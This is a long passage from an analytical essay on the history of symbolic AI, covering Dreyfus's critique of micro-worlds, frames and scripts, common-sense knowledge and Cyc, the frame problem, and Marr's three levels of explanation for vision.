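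Dreyfus thought that what people call the world of the theater or the world of business is an elaboration of the everyday world and presupposes it, so MIT couldn't use such worlds as parts to build the everyday one. Someone who watches a murder on stage stays in her seat because she knows what murder is, what pretending is, and why people pay to see others pretend. She couldn't have worked this out by combining the theater with business, because business depends on the same everyday knowledge of what people want, promise and fear.

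Dreyfus therefore argued that researchers could not build the everyday world by combining micro-worlds. If a micro-world were like the theater, it would already include the everyday world, and there would be nothing left to assemble. If it is only a set of facts, it lacks the everyday world, and joining it to other sets will only make a larger set of facts.

Mathematics, another of his examples, fits less well. Mathematicians have purposes and tastes that come from the rest of life, but a computer can check a proof without having any of them. Some activities seem separable from the everyday world, at least for some tasks, and Dreyfus conceded this for a few other fields.

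Minsky and Papert had already granted part of the argument in 1970, when they wrote that it would be "almost impossibly difficult" to describe flattery to a program that had no concept like purpose or intention. They hoped to solve this problem by finding basic elements, or "structural primitives", that would make all the micro-theories compact and easy to state. They took this hope from physics, where people begin with simplified models of frictionless, rigid bodies.

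Dreyfus agreed that the method works in physics. An astronomer can calculate the earth's orbit from the sun's gravity alone and then add the pull of Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of the sun's mass. The first answer is nearly right, and adding Jupiter doesn't change the law of gravitation. Simple physical systems are informative because complicated ones have the same elements and obey the same laws. Dreyfus saw no reason to assume that everyday understanding is built this way. Haugeland wrote that the blocks world approximates a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". A series of small corrections to the tag "owned" would not produce an understanding of ownership.

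SHRDLU handles owning worst, though, and its treatment of support is much more realistic, since a real arm also has to clear the top of a block before picking it up. Huffman and Waltz, in their work on line drawings, were in nearly the same position as the astronomer, because the geometry of flat surfaces is the same for one block as for a hundred. Dreyfus's objection to the physicist's method is therefore strongest for concepts that depend on human practices, like trading and flattery, and doesn't obviously apply to every concept in the blocks world.

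### How a program learned what an arch is

Perhaps a program that could learn didn't need all of this written into it. Patrick Winston's program, from his 1970 MIT thesis, was the laboratory's best example of learning, and Minsky and Papert go through it step by step in *Vision and Description*.

A teacher shows the program a scene of one brick lying across two upright bricks and labels the scene an arch. The program describes the scene as a network of objects and relations, such as one brick supporting another, and stores the network under the name ARCH. In the next scene the uprights touch. The program compares this scene with its stored networks, finds that ARCH is the closest match, and records the difference. When the teacher says that this scene is not an arch, the program marks contact between the uprights as forbidden. The teacher also rejects a scene that lacks the support relations,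 so the program marks support as required.

Finally, the teacher replaces the top brick with a wedge and says that the result is still an arch. The program looks for the smallest class it knows that includes both bricks and wedges, which is "prism", so it now defines an arch as a prism supported by two upright blocks that don't touch. If the new top had been a pyramid, the program would have had to use the broader class "object".

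In his 2010 lecture *Learning*, Winston emphasized that the program learns something definite from every example, whereas other methods need thousands. A scene that just fails to be an arch, which he called a near miss, always narrows the program's description of an arch, and a real arch that differs from earlier ones always widens it.

Dreyfus objected that Winston had done the important part himself by choosing which features went into the program's descriptions. The program could identify contact between the uprights as the problem only because contact was one of the few features described. Any two photographs of blocks also differ in their shadows, the grain of the wood and the angle of the camera, but the program never had to rule these out. Winston confirmed this in his own lecture, saying that a programmer's first move is to get "off the picture as quickly as possible" and into symbols,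 which leave out how tall the blocks are and what they're made of. Dreyfus thought the ability to pick out the relevant features was what a theory of learning should explain, and Winston's task left it out.

Minsky and Papert openly acknowledged that such programs came with many built-in "innate ideas". They answered the complaint "You programmed it to do that!" by saying that learning comes in degrees of autonomy, from a child playing alone to a student with a superb teacher. Their reply fairly answers the objection that the program learned nothing, but Dreyfus was asking what the program had before it learned anything.

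Minsky and Papert also imagined how a child might learn the same concept without a teacher. The child has a toy car and wants to build an obstacle that takes two hands to get past. If the uprights touch, the car can't get through, and if nothing lies across them, getting through is too easy. A brick or a wedge on top makes a good obstacle. The child reaches the same description as Winston's program, but the contact between the uprights matters to him because it stops the car. This comes close to what Dreyfus meant by a world of purposes. Minsky and Papert admitted that the word "play" concealed some "supremely important conditions", among them that the child can tell why an attempt went wrong. They also noted that the program's description doesn't explicitly mention a hole, which is the part of an arch that a child with a car cares about most.

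The steps did prove useful elsewhere. Winston reported that his colleague Ryszard Michalski, of the University of Illinois, used them in a program that wrote descriptions of soybean diseases, and that the descriptions were better than those in the plant pathology books. But here too, people had chosen the 35 features before the program started.

### Chess, mass spectra and infections

Dreyfus conceded that some real activities, most clearly chess, are already nearly micro-worlds. Mass spectrometry is another example. A chemist breaks up a sample and weighs the fragments, and a Stanford program called DENDRAL used the weights to work out which molecules the sample might contain. The program needed a lot of chemistry but no knowledge of social behavior. Some medical diagnosis is similar. MYCIN, also from Stanford, recommended treatments for blood infections and meningitis by applying several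 hundred rules to the patient's symptoms and test results.

In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments that MYCIN and human doctors had proposed for ten cases of meningitis, without knowing who had proposed each one. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's proposals acceptable, against 62.5 percent for the best doctor. Ten cases are not many, but the result doesn't fit the claim in Dreyfus's later paper *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that this approach can't even produce expert systems as good as experts.

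In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus described micro-worlds as areas where the solution doesn't depend on common sense, which explains why systems built for them work at all. He gave the "knowledge engineering" of Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, as an example of the retreat to such areas. Medicine is such an area only when a doctor is present. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would treat cholera with two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. This would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the diarrhea first. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhea too.

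The concession also makes the argument more precise. Whether a domain is artificial or natural, the important question is whether someone has settled in advance which of its features could be relevant. Dreyfus later wrote that AI programmers had limited themselves to micro-worlds to avoid the relevance problem. The rules settle relevance for chess players, and instruments partly settle it for chemists. It is hard to know how much common sense most other occupations require until someone has tried to do them without it.

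### What came out of the blocks world

Dreyfus concluded that the field had mistaken about five years of stagnation for progress. Waltz's filter, which labelled line drawings by removing possible labels that conflicted with those at neighboring corners, is good evidence that he was wrong about the stagnation.

Alan Mackworth had been working on the same drawings, and Eugene Freuder shared an office with Waltz at MIT. As Mackworth and Freuder (1993) recall, Mackworth had found that ordinary search methods led to a combinatorial explosion. In 1977 Mackworth published a simpler and more general version of the filter. It works on any of what are now called constraint satisfaction problems, which consist of variables, a list of possible values for each, and constraints on which values can go together.

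Suppose three talks, A, B and C, have to go into three time slots, with A before B and B before C. If each talk could go in any slot, there would be 27 possible timetables, but we can find the right one without trying them all. B can't be in slot 1, because A comes before it, or in slot 3, because C comes after it, so B is in slot 2. That leaves slot 1 for A and slot 3 for C.

The general version also explained why Waltz's program had been so fast. Suppose there are *e* constraints, each between two variables with at most *d* values. Checking a constraint means comparing at most *d*² pairs of values. The filter has to check it again only when one of its variables loses a value, which can happen at most *d* times per variable. The total work therefore grows at most in proportion to *e* × *d* × *d*², or *ed*³. In a flat drawing, the number of lines grows at most in proportion to the number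 of corners, so with a fixed catalogue of labels, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the drawing, much as Waltz had observed.

The filter can leave a problem unsolved. If three exams must all be at different times and there are only two slots, no timetable exists. The filter still deletes nothing, because whichever slot one exam takes, each of the other two, considered alone, could take the remaining slot. A program then has to search, and it can run the filter again after each guess.

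*Constraint Processing* describes scene labelling as probably the first problem formalized in this way, and the filtering technique as still central to the field. Researchers studying toy blocks had found a method now used to schedule factories and airline crews.

This is a real gain, but not the one MIT intended. In Minsky and Papert's 1973 proposal, Waltz hoped to adapt his labels to curved objects and to poorly lit offices, homes and hospitals. Instead, the filter spread without the labels. It is general because it contains nothing about blocks. Before it can work on a timetable, a person has to solve the relevance problem by listing the variables, the values and the constraints.

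### Particular failures and a general denial

The failures of the 1970s don't prove that nobody can extend a micro-world, just as the slowdown of the 1960s didn't prove that AI's methods were exhausted. The New York Review of Books reviewer of Dreyfus's 1972 book separated its record of slow progress from its general reasons for thinking that failure was inevitable, and considered the reasons more important. The 1979 essay should be read the same way. Its record covers only a few programs, and Papert's old reply, that the failures of small projects prove little, applies to them too. Haugeland generously credited Winograd's group with an important scientific discovery, that the world "cannot be decomposed into independent fragments". Their results are some evidence for this, but so large a claim would need much more.

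A machine can now handle Haugeland's offer. The Universe of Discourse describes a conversation from February 2026 in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, was asked to imagine that it controlled a blocks world and was then offered a squirt gun for a big red block. Claude answered that it had no way to accept a squirt gun but could add a red block if the user wanted one. When pressed, it agreed to the deal and suggested that it might use the gun to threaten uncooperative pyramids. This was one playful conversation, but it is far beyond anything SHRDLU could do. It doesn't show that micro-worlds can grow into a world, because Anthropic made Claude by training it on text about practically everything, not by joining micro-worlds together. Haugeland had written that there were no natural boundaries around what might matter in a trade, and training Claude didn't require anyone to set such boundaries.

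Dreyfus's argument therefore depends mostly on the dilemma about sub-worlds, which has a gap. Joining sets of facts produces only a larger set of facts, but a large enough set might do what a small one can't, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. To close the gap, Dreyfus needed to show that the skills and practices behind the everyday world are not just more facts and rules. The theater and business examples show that these activities depend on much that lies outside them. Minsky and Papert could accept this and still hold that what lies outside is large, finite and possible to write down.

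## Can common sense be written down as facts and rules?

In the 1970s, several researchers proposed ways to write down common sense. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Minsky complained that most theories in AI and psychology used ingredients "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain how fast and how well people think. He proposed a larger unit, the frame. Roger Schank at Yale proposed scripts, and Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd designed a language called KRL. Dreyfus spent the second half of his 1979 essay on these proposals, which were harder to criticize than SHRDLU because they dealt with everyday subjects such as living rooms, restaurants and marriage.

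### Frames and chairs

A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold whatever is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots that the program fills with details of the particular case, and a slot can have conditions, such as accepting only a person. Most slots have a default value, which the program replaces as soon as it has better information. A program with a birthday frame can therefore assume that there will be presents even if no one has mentioned them.

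Minsky's first worked example is a cube. Someone looking at it sees face A on the left and face B on the right. When she walks to the right, A disappears, B becomes the left face, and a new face, C, appears. A program that analyzed every view from scratch would lose its information about A and have to work out B again. A program that uses frames has one frame for each view and a link for the movement between views. It puts B into the left slot of the second frame and keeps A in a slot for a hidden face. If she walks back, it can restore the first view without analyzing anything.

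Minsky admitted that the scheme was incomplete and that he talked about attaching conditions to slots as though the method were obvious. Dreyfus thought philosophy had already tried something similar. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had described the mind as approaching each object with a structured set of expectations. He found that describing the expectations for even one object required describing more and more of what a person knows about the world, and in old age he called the work an infinite task.

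Dreyfus used the chair as his example. Minsky had suggested describing a few typical chairs and treating the rest as variations on them. If an object fitted none of the descriptions, a program could check whether it was something one can sit on. Dreyfus replied that legs, seats and backs come in all shapes, and that we often recognize a part as a leg only because we have already recognized the chair. "Something one can sit on" doesn't help much, since it also describes saddles, thrones and toilets. An object is a chair because of its place among tables, meals, desks and tired people. If our knees bent the other way, like a flamingo's, our chairs would be no use for sitting. People also know how to get into and out of deck chairs, dentist's chairs and beanbag chairs, and how to sit differently at a job interview than at a bar.

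This is a good description of what people know about chairs, but it is less clear how much of it a program needs. Many people who have never ridden a horse can recognize a saddle. Lenat, who tried to write common sense down, used a real case against Dreyfus. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described a patient, Madeleine, who was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. She had learned most of what she knew from books that other people read to her, and she was articulate and well informed. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings and a body that moved around in the world. The sociologist Harry Collins took up the dispute in *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), a review of Dreyfus's book. He accepted Dreyfus's predictions but found serious faults in the theory behind them, and he thought that belonging to a society mattered more than having a typical body. Madeleine's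 case suggests that people can pick up much of common sense through language, though it doesn't show that common sense can be written as a list of rules.

### What the waitress was wearing

A script is a frame for a sequence of events. In Schank's restaurant script, the customer goes in, finds a table, sits down, gets a menu, chooses, and tells the waitress what he wants. He then eats, asks for the check, leaves a tip, pays the cashier and goes out. Schank wrote these steps using about a dozen primitive acts, such as moving oneself, transferring possession and passing on information. Given a story in which John ordered lobster and left a large tip, a program with this script could answer that he ate the lobster, even if that fact was missing from the story.

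Dreyfus proposed further questions. Was the waitress wearing clothes when she came to the table? Did she walk forward or backward? Did the customer put the food in his mouth or in his ear? If the program can't answer these, he wrote, its correct answers were tricks or lucky guesses, and it has understood nothing about restaurants.

Schank could have added the answers, but Dreyfus could have thought of more questions. A better reply is that these facts don't belong in the restaurant script. People wear clothes and walk forward in shops and offices too, so a program could store these facts once, in a general frame for people in public, and use them wherever they applied. The questions therefore show that nobody can understand restaurants from a restaurant script alone, which is the same difficulty Dreyfus found in joining micro-worlds. They don't show that a large system of linked scripts would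 fail. Dreyfus also went too far in saying that the program understood nothing, since a child may know what menus are for but not understand tipping. But he was right to ask questions that no person would get wrong, because a program that fails them must reach its correct answers differently from the way people do.

### Three possible bachelors

Bobrow and Winograd accepted much of this. In KRL, a program describes an object mainly by comparing it with a typical example, and how it makes the comparison can depend on its current task. Winograd explained why with the word "bachelor", which looks easy to define as a man who has never married. Suppose someone is giving a party and asks a friend to suggest some nice bachelors.

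- Arthur has lived happily with Alice for five years. They have a two-year-old daughter but never married.
- Bruce married his friend Barbara to avoid the draft. They have never lived together, and he dates other women.
- Father Gregory is a Catholic bishop.

Arthur and Father Gregory fit the definition, but the host could fairly complain if either turned up as a promised bachelor. Bruce doesn't fit it, yet the host might be happy with him. Winograd thought one could invent such cases forever. He suggested that the word "bachelor" brings to mind a typical bachelor with a cluster of properties, such as being available for marriage and not living as though married. A real person can have only some of these properties.

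Which of them matter depends on who is asking. To a tax office, Bruce is married and Arthur is single. The program therefore needs to know the current context, which KRL treated as more information to store, such as the program's goals and what it was attending to. Dreyfus thought Winograd understood the problem better than anyone else in the field but still needed to explain how a program could tell which context it was in.

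### The circle

Dreyfus's general argument about context can be set out in five steps:

1. A situation has indefinitely many features, and a program can't examine them all, so it has to select the relevant ones.
2. Which features are relevant depends on the context.
3. To select the relevant features, the program must therefore already have recognized the context.
4. But it can recognize the context only from relevant features, which it must already have selected.
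5. Neither task can come first, so the program can't start.

A program needs the right context to be sure it has recognized the right features, but it can start with a guess. Minsky intended frames to work this way. The program uses partial evidence to select a frame, then runs a test specified by the frame to check whether the frame is suitable. If the test fails, how it failed helps the program choose a replacement. Minsky wrote that thinking begins with "suggestive but imperfect plans and images" and replaces them with better ones.

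Suppose a program always checks a room for a few things, such as people, furniture and decorations. It finds balloons and tries the birthday frame, so it looks for a cake and presents. It finds neither, but it does find posters of a candidate and a television showing election results. The program switches to a frame for election parties, and the posters, which it would have ignored at a birthday, are now relevant. It did not need to know the context before it started looking at features.

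The circle therefore does not rule out approximate or iterative solutions. But guessing works only if the program has a suitable frame, can find it quickly, and can tell a serious misfit from a harmless one. It should keep the birthday party frame when there is no cake, but drop the frame when it is nobody's birthday. Dreyfus later objected that a program with millions of frames would need other frames to pick out the right one, and then others to pick out those. That would follow if choosing a frame required a full understanding of the situation, but simple clues might be enough, as balloons are in the party example. Whether they are enough for everyday life is an empirical question. Minsky's paper proposed a design but did not report any program that used it.

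### The regress

Dreyfus's other general argument concerns exceptions. He illustrated it in a lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998), with one of Eugene Charniak's children's stories. Janet is about to buy Jack a kite for his birthday when Penny stops her. Penny says that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. The last kite mentioned is the one Jack owns, but any four-year-old knows that "it" refers to the new kite, which would go back to the store.

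A program might get this right if it had a rule that people don't want two things of the same kind. It is hard to say where the rule should go, because it isn't particularly about birthdays, presents or toys. It also doesn't hold for dollar bills, marbles or cookies. These exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Every rule of everyday life has exceptions, so it holds only "other things being equal".
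2. To apply a rule, a program must first establish that other things are equal in this case.
3. If it does this by means of further rules, they have exceptions too, and it needs still more rules in order to apply them.
4. No finite list of rules can complete the series.
5. Something other than rules must therefore settle when a rule applies.

Dreyfus thought that common sense could not be written down as facts and rules because it rests on shared human practices. He wrote that when we explain why we act as we do, we sooner or later stop giving reasons and say that this is simply what people do.

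Even if the earlier steps of Dreyfus's argument are right, it doesn't follow that only human practices can end the regress. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but demands that every rule of inference be written down as another premise, and so never reaches the conclusion. Computers can still perform logical inferences because at some point they carry out a step without consulting a rule about whether to do so. A program could stop Dreyfus's regress in the same way, although it might stop in the wrong place and conclude, for example, that Jack must return his second marble.

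The second step is more doubtful. People usually act on the assumption that other things are equal, without checking first, until something suggests otherwise, and they are sometimes wrong.

### Logic with exceptions, and the frame problem

Standard logic cannot handle such assumptions. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows after one adds more. But someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, and withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning and began to formalize it in the late 1970s. In a note on his own work, McCarthy (1986) calls it the most important change to his program of building machines that reason in logic. He writes that he had partly anticipated it in 1958, but that his attempts to work it out then only confused him.

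In 1980 McCarthy explained his method, circumscription, with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that GPS had solved, in which the travelers have only a small boat to cross a river. Someone hears the puzzle and proposes walking upstream to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, then wonders whether the boat leaks or the oars are missing. Nobody could exclude all such possibilities in advance, so McCarthy used a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. Under circumscription, the program treats as obstacles only those that follow from the facts it has.

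This replies directly to the regress, because "other things being equal" becomes part of the logic and nobody has to spell it out. The program still needs a lot of knowledge, though. If the story mentions that the oars have floated away, the program has to know that losing the oars can prevent someone from using a rowboat.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had discovered a related difficulty in 1969, which they named the frame problem. (The name has nothing to do with Minsky's frames.) To prove that a person can phone someone by looking up the number and dialing it, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. In standard logic, someone has to state what every action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. With *m* properties and *n* actions, that can require up to *m* × *n* statements, or 5,000 for 100 properties and 50 actions.

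Non-monotonic logic seemed to offer an easy solution, a single rule that things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale found a simple case in which the rule fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The program should conclude that Fred dies, which counts as one abnormal change. But it could equally conclude that the gun unloaded itself during the wait and Fred survived. That also counts as one abnormal change, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the sensible story.

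Raymond Reiter published one of the best-known solutions in 1991, building on earlier work by other logicians. It has one statement for each property:

*A property holds after an action if and only if the action makes it hold, or it held already and the action does not end it.*

For the gun, this means it is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action neither fired nor unloaded it. Waiting doesn't fire or unload the gun, so it stays loaded and Fred dies. The 100 properties now need 100 statements instead of 5,000.

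Reiter's solution depends on a complete list of the actions that can affect each property. A programmer can supply one for SHRDLU's table, but in ordinary life something not on the list may happen, such as the powder getting wet or Fred's sister taking out the cartridge. The logicians solved the problem of inferring what stays the same once someone has stated everything that can change it, but not the relevance problem, which many philosophers also call the frame problem.

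Daniel Dennett illustrated this broader problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it stands outside the room, busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences one at a time.

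Dreyfus was therefore right in 2007 to call the frame problem unsolved, if he meant the broad version. But a fast search with good defaults might be able to ignore irrelevant facts without checking each one, just as the program in the election example never checks the color of the carpet.

### McCarthy's reply

In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), a response to a piece by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, McCarthy accepted that their history was roughly right as far as it went and that the common sense problem was still unsolved. But he denied that this proved it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, and the idea of formal non-monotonic reasoning had taken another twenty years. "It's just a fact that science takes a long time," he wrote. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, he also called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original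 scope.

The Dreyfus brothers had suggested that there might be no theory of everyday physics simpler than a list of typical cases. A child who plays with water for years may acquire a stock of typical situations and skilled responses, along with an ability to see what a new situation resembles. McCarthy replied that a typical case that covers many situations is already as general as a theory. He also complained that they hadn't described the ability to see resemblances, even though their account relied mostly on it. That ability would have to match the parts of two situations as well as the wholes. And people might not notice the steps they take to recognize a resemblance, because they observe very little of what their brains do.

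These would be good objections to a proof of impossibility, but Dreyfus didn't have such a proof. McCarthy, though, had no strong evidence that logic would eventually succeed. He defended it again in his 1996 review of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the latest edition of Dreyfus's book, and complained that Dreyfus had paid little attention to recent work. By then Winograd had given up on AI, and *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* counts him among the researchers who did so because the problem had remained unsolved for so long.

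### Cyc

Douglas Lenat took a more direct approach and tried to write common sense down. In the 1970s he had built programs that searched for new mathematical ideas. They made some promising discoveries but then stopped making progress, and he concluded that they contained too little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, named after "encyclopedia", at a research consortium in Texas. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, the system would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments, according to a history by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025).

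His staff wrote down facts that other books leave out, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts (Lenat 1995). Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat pointed out that hardly anyone would print such statements, because readers would find them confusing or insulting. These facts closely resemble the ones Dreyfus had asked about in his restaurant example.

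Cyc's designers also had answers to the circle and the regress. Most of the rules held only by default, and when two rules conflicted, the system compared the arguments for each conclusion. The designers stopped trying to keep all the knowledge consistent and divided it into thousands of contexts. In one context vampires don't exist, and in another Dracula is a vampire. This prevents contradictions, but a person or program still has to choose the right context for a question.

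Cyc grew far beyond the early estimates of what common sense would require. Minsky and Papert had expected fewer than a million statements to be enough, and according to Dreyfus's lecture, Minsky once thought about 100,000 facts would do. Cyc had about a million by 1994. By Lenat's death in 2023, it had more than 25 million rules and had taken over 2,000 person-years of work, according to his obituary, Dignity Memorial's *Douglas Lenat*. Liu, in *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million, or a little under $7 a rule.

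Cyc did have commercial uses, including finding patients for clinical studies and looking for insider dealing, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). In one case, an organizational chart showed that two employees had once been desk neighbors. Cyc inferred that they knew each other and flagged possible insider dealing. The rule has exceptions, since desk neighbors may work different shifts, but these matter little when a person will check the result, as with MYCIN's prescriptions. For each new job, staff had to interview experts, read the customer's documents and enter what they learned.

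Cyc never began to learn on its own as Lenat had predicted. Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence, and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was writing a paper with Lenat in the last year of Lenat's life, is more sympathetic. But in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, he too calls the system unwieldy, and he thinks the biggest problem from an academic point of view is that it is proprietary. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

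Cyc is much better evidence for Dreyfus than the small projects of the 1970s, because Papert had blamed the early failures on a lack of people and money, and Cyc had both for decades. It is strong evidence against the view that a few hundred thousand statements would let a machine learn the rest by itself. It is weaker evidence that no set of facts and rules could ever be enough, because outsiders could rarely examine the system closely enough to tell why it failed. The missing knowledge may have been impossible to state, but Cyc may also have reasoned too slowly over the knowledge it had, or selected the wrong contexts. Either of those problems would be a flaw in the program and wouldn't show that people can't put common sense into words.

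## What did Marr think an explanation of vision must contain?

Dreyfus asked whether programmers could write down what people know, whereas Marr asked what people learn from a program that works. Marr had first faced that question while studying brain cells.

In the early 1950s the physiologist Horace Barlow recorded from single cells in the frog's retina and found some that respond best to a small dark disc moving back and forth. A live frog that sees such a disc turns toward it, jumps and snaps, so the cells looked like "bug detectors". In 1972 Charles Gross and his colleagues reported cells in the monkey's brain that respond to hands. That same year, Barlow argued that describing what single nerve cells do, and how they affect one another, is enough to understand how the brain works.

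Marr had believed much the same. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. He treated it as a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million large cells could learn more than 200 patterns. But as he recalls in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the theory disappointed him even if it was correct, because it didn't show how to program a mechanical arm. It suggested that the arm would need a large, simple memory, but not what to put in it. Gross's discovery had the same shortcoming, since finding a hand detector in a monkey didn't show how to program one. Marr compared studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, which make sense once one knows some aerodynamics.

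Marr thought the best way to find out what is difficult about a task is to try to do it, so he moved to MIT.

### Separating paint from light

One theory that impressed him there came from Edwin Land and John McCann, and Berthold Horn of MIT developed it further. The brightness of a point in an image depends on both the surface and the light falling on it, so a dark patch may be due to dark paint or dim light. To tell these apart, Land and McCann used the fact that lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, while paint often changes abruptly.

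Suppose a camera measures these brightnesses along a wall: 100, 98, 96, 48, 47, 46. Each value is about 98 percent of the one before, except where it falls from 96 to 48. A program can attribute the small changes to the lighting and ignore them. From the one large change, it calculates that the paint on the right reflects half as much light as the paint on the left.

The method works wherever the assumption about lighting and paint is true. It will give the wrong result for a shadow with a sharp edge, and one can predict this without running the program. Marr later decided that people don't see color this way, but he thought the theory had the right form. It specified first what to compute and which fact about the world made the computation possible, and only then how to carry it out.

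He thought AI had mostly skipped the first part. Researchers had treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task, and often they had to run the program to find out whether it could handle a new case.

### The cash register

Marr illustrated the missing part with a supermarket cash register, which he described at three levels. The top level is the computational theory, which covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds. To explain why it doesn't multiply instead, Marr listed what shoppers expect of a bill:

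- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something.
- The order in which the cashier takes the goods doesn't affect the total.
- Dividing the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect the total.
- Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing.

Mathematicians call these the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr wrote that, by a theorem, these rules define addition, so addition is the right operation for a cash register.

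That isn't quite right, because other operations obey the same four algebraic rules. A shop could cube every price, add the cubes and charge the cube root of the result, so that two one-dollar items would cost about $1.26. Objecting that the items cost $2 when bought separately assumes ordinary addition, which the rules were supposed to establish. If prices are in whole cents, it is enough to add a rule that raising an item's price by one cent raises the bill by one cent. By the rule for zero, a free item and an item costing *y* cents come to *y* cents. Raising the price of the free item to *x* cents, one cent at a time, then raises the bill to *x* + *y*. The mistake does little harm to Marr's case because he gave his reasons separately from any machine, which lets anyone find and fix it.

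The middle, algorithmic level consists of a representation for the numbers and a procedure for adding them. To add 37 and 25 in ordinary numerals, we add 7 and 5 to get 12, write down 2, carry 1, and get 62. In binary the same sum is 100101 + 11001 = 111110, and we carry when a column reaches two instead of ten. The procedure doesn't work for XXXVII and XXV, which have no columns. Every representation makes some information explicit and other information hard to recover. In ordinary numerals it is obvious that 1,000 is a power of ten, but not that 1,024 is a power of two. The latter is obvious in binary, where 1,024 is a one followed by ten zeros.

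The implementation level is the physical device that runs the algorithm. A child adding with a pencil may use the same carrying rule that the transistors in a cash register implement. Marr's favorite unusual example was a computer that Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

Marr thought an explanation could fail by being at the wrong level. The spot we see after staring at a light bulb can be explained mainly by hardware. The Necker cube is a wire-frame drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Some circuit in the brain presumably has two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that left out the fact that the drawing fits two different solid cubes.

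Earlier versions of the scheme had four levels. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) separated mechanisms, such as adders and memories, from the components they are made of, such as transistors and neurons. Marr and the physicist Tomaso Poggio used the same four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* and called them "nearly independent". Marr merged these two lower levels, mechanisms and components, into one in *Vision*.

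### Two types of theory

Not every problem has a tidy computational theory. In a short paper, "Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View", Marr (1977) distinguished two types of solution.

A Type 1 theory is a clean computational theory that can be stated apart from any program. Marr's example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into simple waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians understand exactly what it is and what it is for. A digital computer and a laser with photographic plates can both calculate it, using different algorithms. When Shmuel Winograd published a faster algorithm in 1976, Marr remarked that it added nothing to the understanding of Fourier analysis itself. Once someone has found a Type 1 theory, nobody has to find it again, and Marr thought this was what allowed a field to make progress.

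A Type 2 theory describes a solution in which many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr's example is protein folding. A long chain of amino acids moves about in a fluid under many forces. Only a few matter at any moment, but those are decisive, and they keep changing. A simplified theory has to leave out some forces, any of which may be crucial at some stage. In 1977 the most promising approach was to simulate the whole process in detail until the chain settled down, though a trained neural network, AlphaFold, has since proved far better at predicting the final shape.

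Marr saw the two types as ends of a spectrum, and he didn't think a Type 2 theory was necessarily a failure. His own account of how people tell textures apart was Type 2. He thought the grammar of English might be too, if it was only a set of useful conventions for turning a thought into a string of words.

Nobody can be sure that a problem has no Type 1 theory. A programmer makes thousands of small decisions just to get a large program running, and these can hide the few that would have led to a clean theory. Marr therefore wanted a Type 2 theory to perform well, since good performance might be its only virtue.

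By this standard he judged most of the famous early programs to be failures, including ELIZA, SHRDLU, Evans's program for IQ-test puzzles and James Slagle's program for solving calculus problems. He thought each was either too simple to be an interesting Type 1 theory or too complex and poor in performance to be taken seriously as a Type 2 theory. He did not go through the programs one by one, and he was harsh on some of them. SHRDLU performed well in its simulated tabletop world and fell short only as an account of how people understand English, which is how Winograd had presented it.

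Marr acknowledged one early success, Waltz's program for labelling line drawings, which he called a Type 2 theory. This is surprising, because Waltz's catalogue of legal corners comes from geometry and anyone can state it without mentioning a program. Such classifications depend heavily on who makes them, as Marr admitted when he discussed chess. He wrote that capturing the opponent's king defines the goal of the game but is hardly an adequate theory of how to play it. He left researchers to judge when a theory is adequate, as mathematicians judge when a result deserves to count as a substantial new theorem.

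Marr criticized the researchers less harshly than their programs. He thought exploratory work was necessary, and Slagle's had led to MACSYMA, a widely useful system for algebra. He thought the researchers' mistake was to overestimate what their explorations had achieved, but wrote that only a "sour, crabbed and unadventurous spirit" would hold this against the field.

### Mimicry

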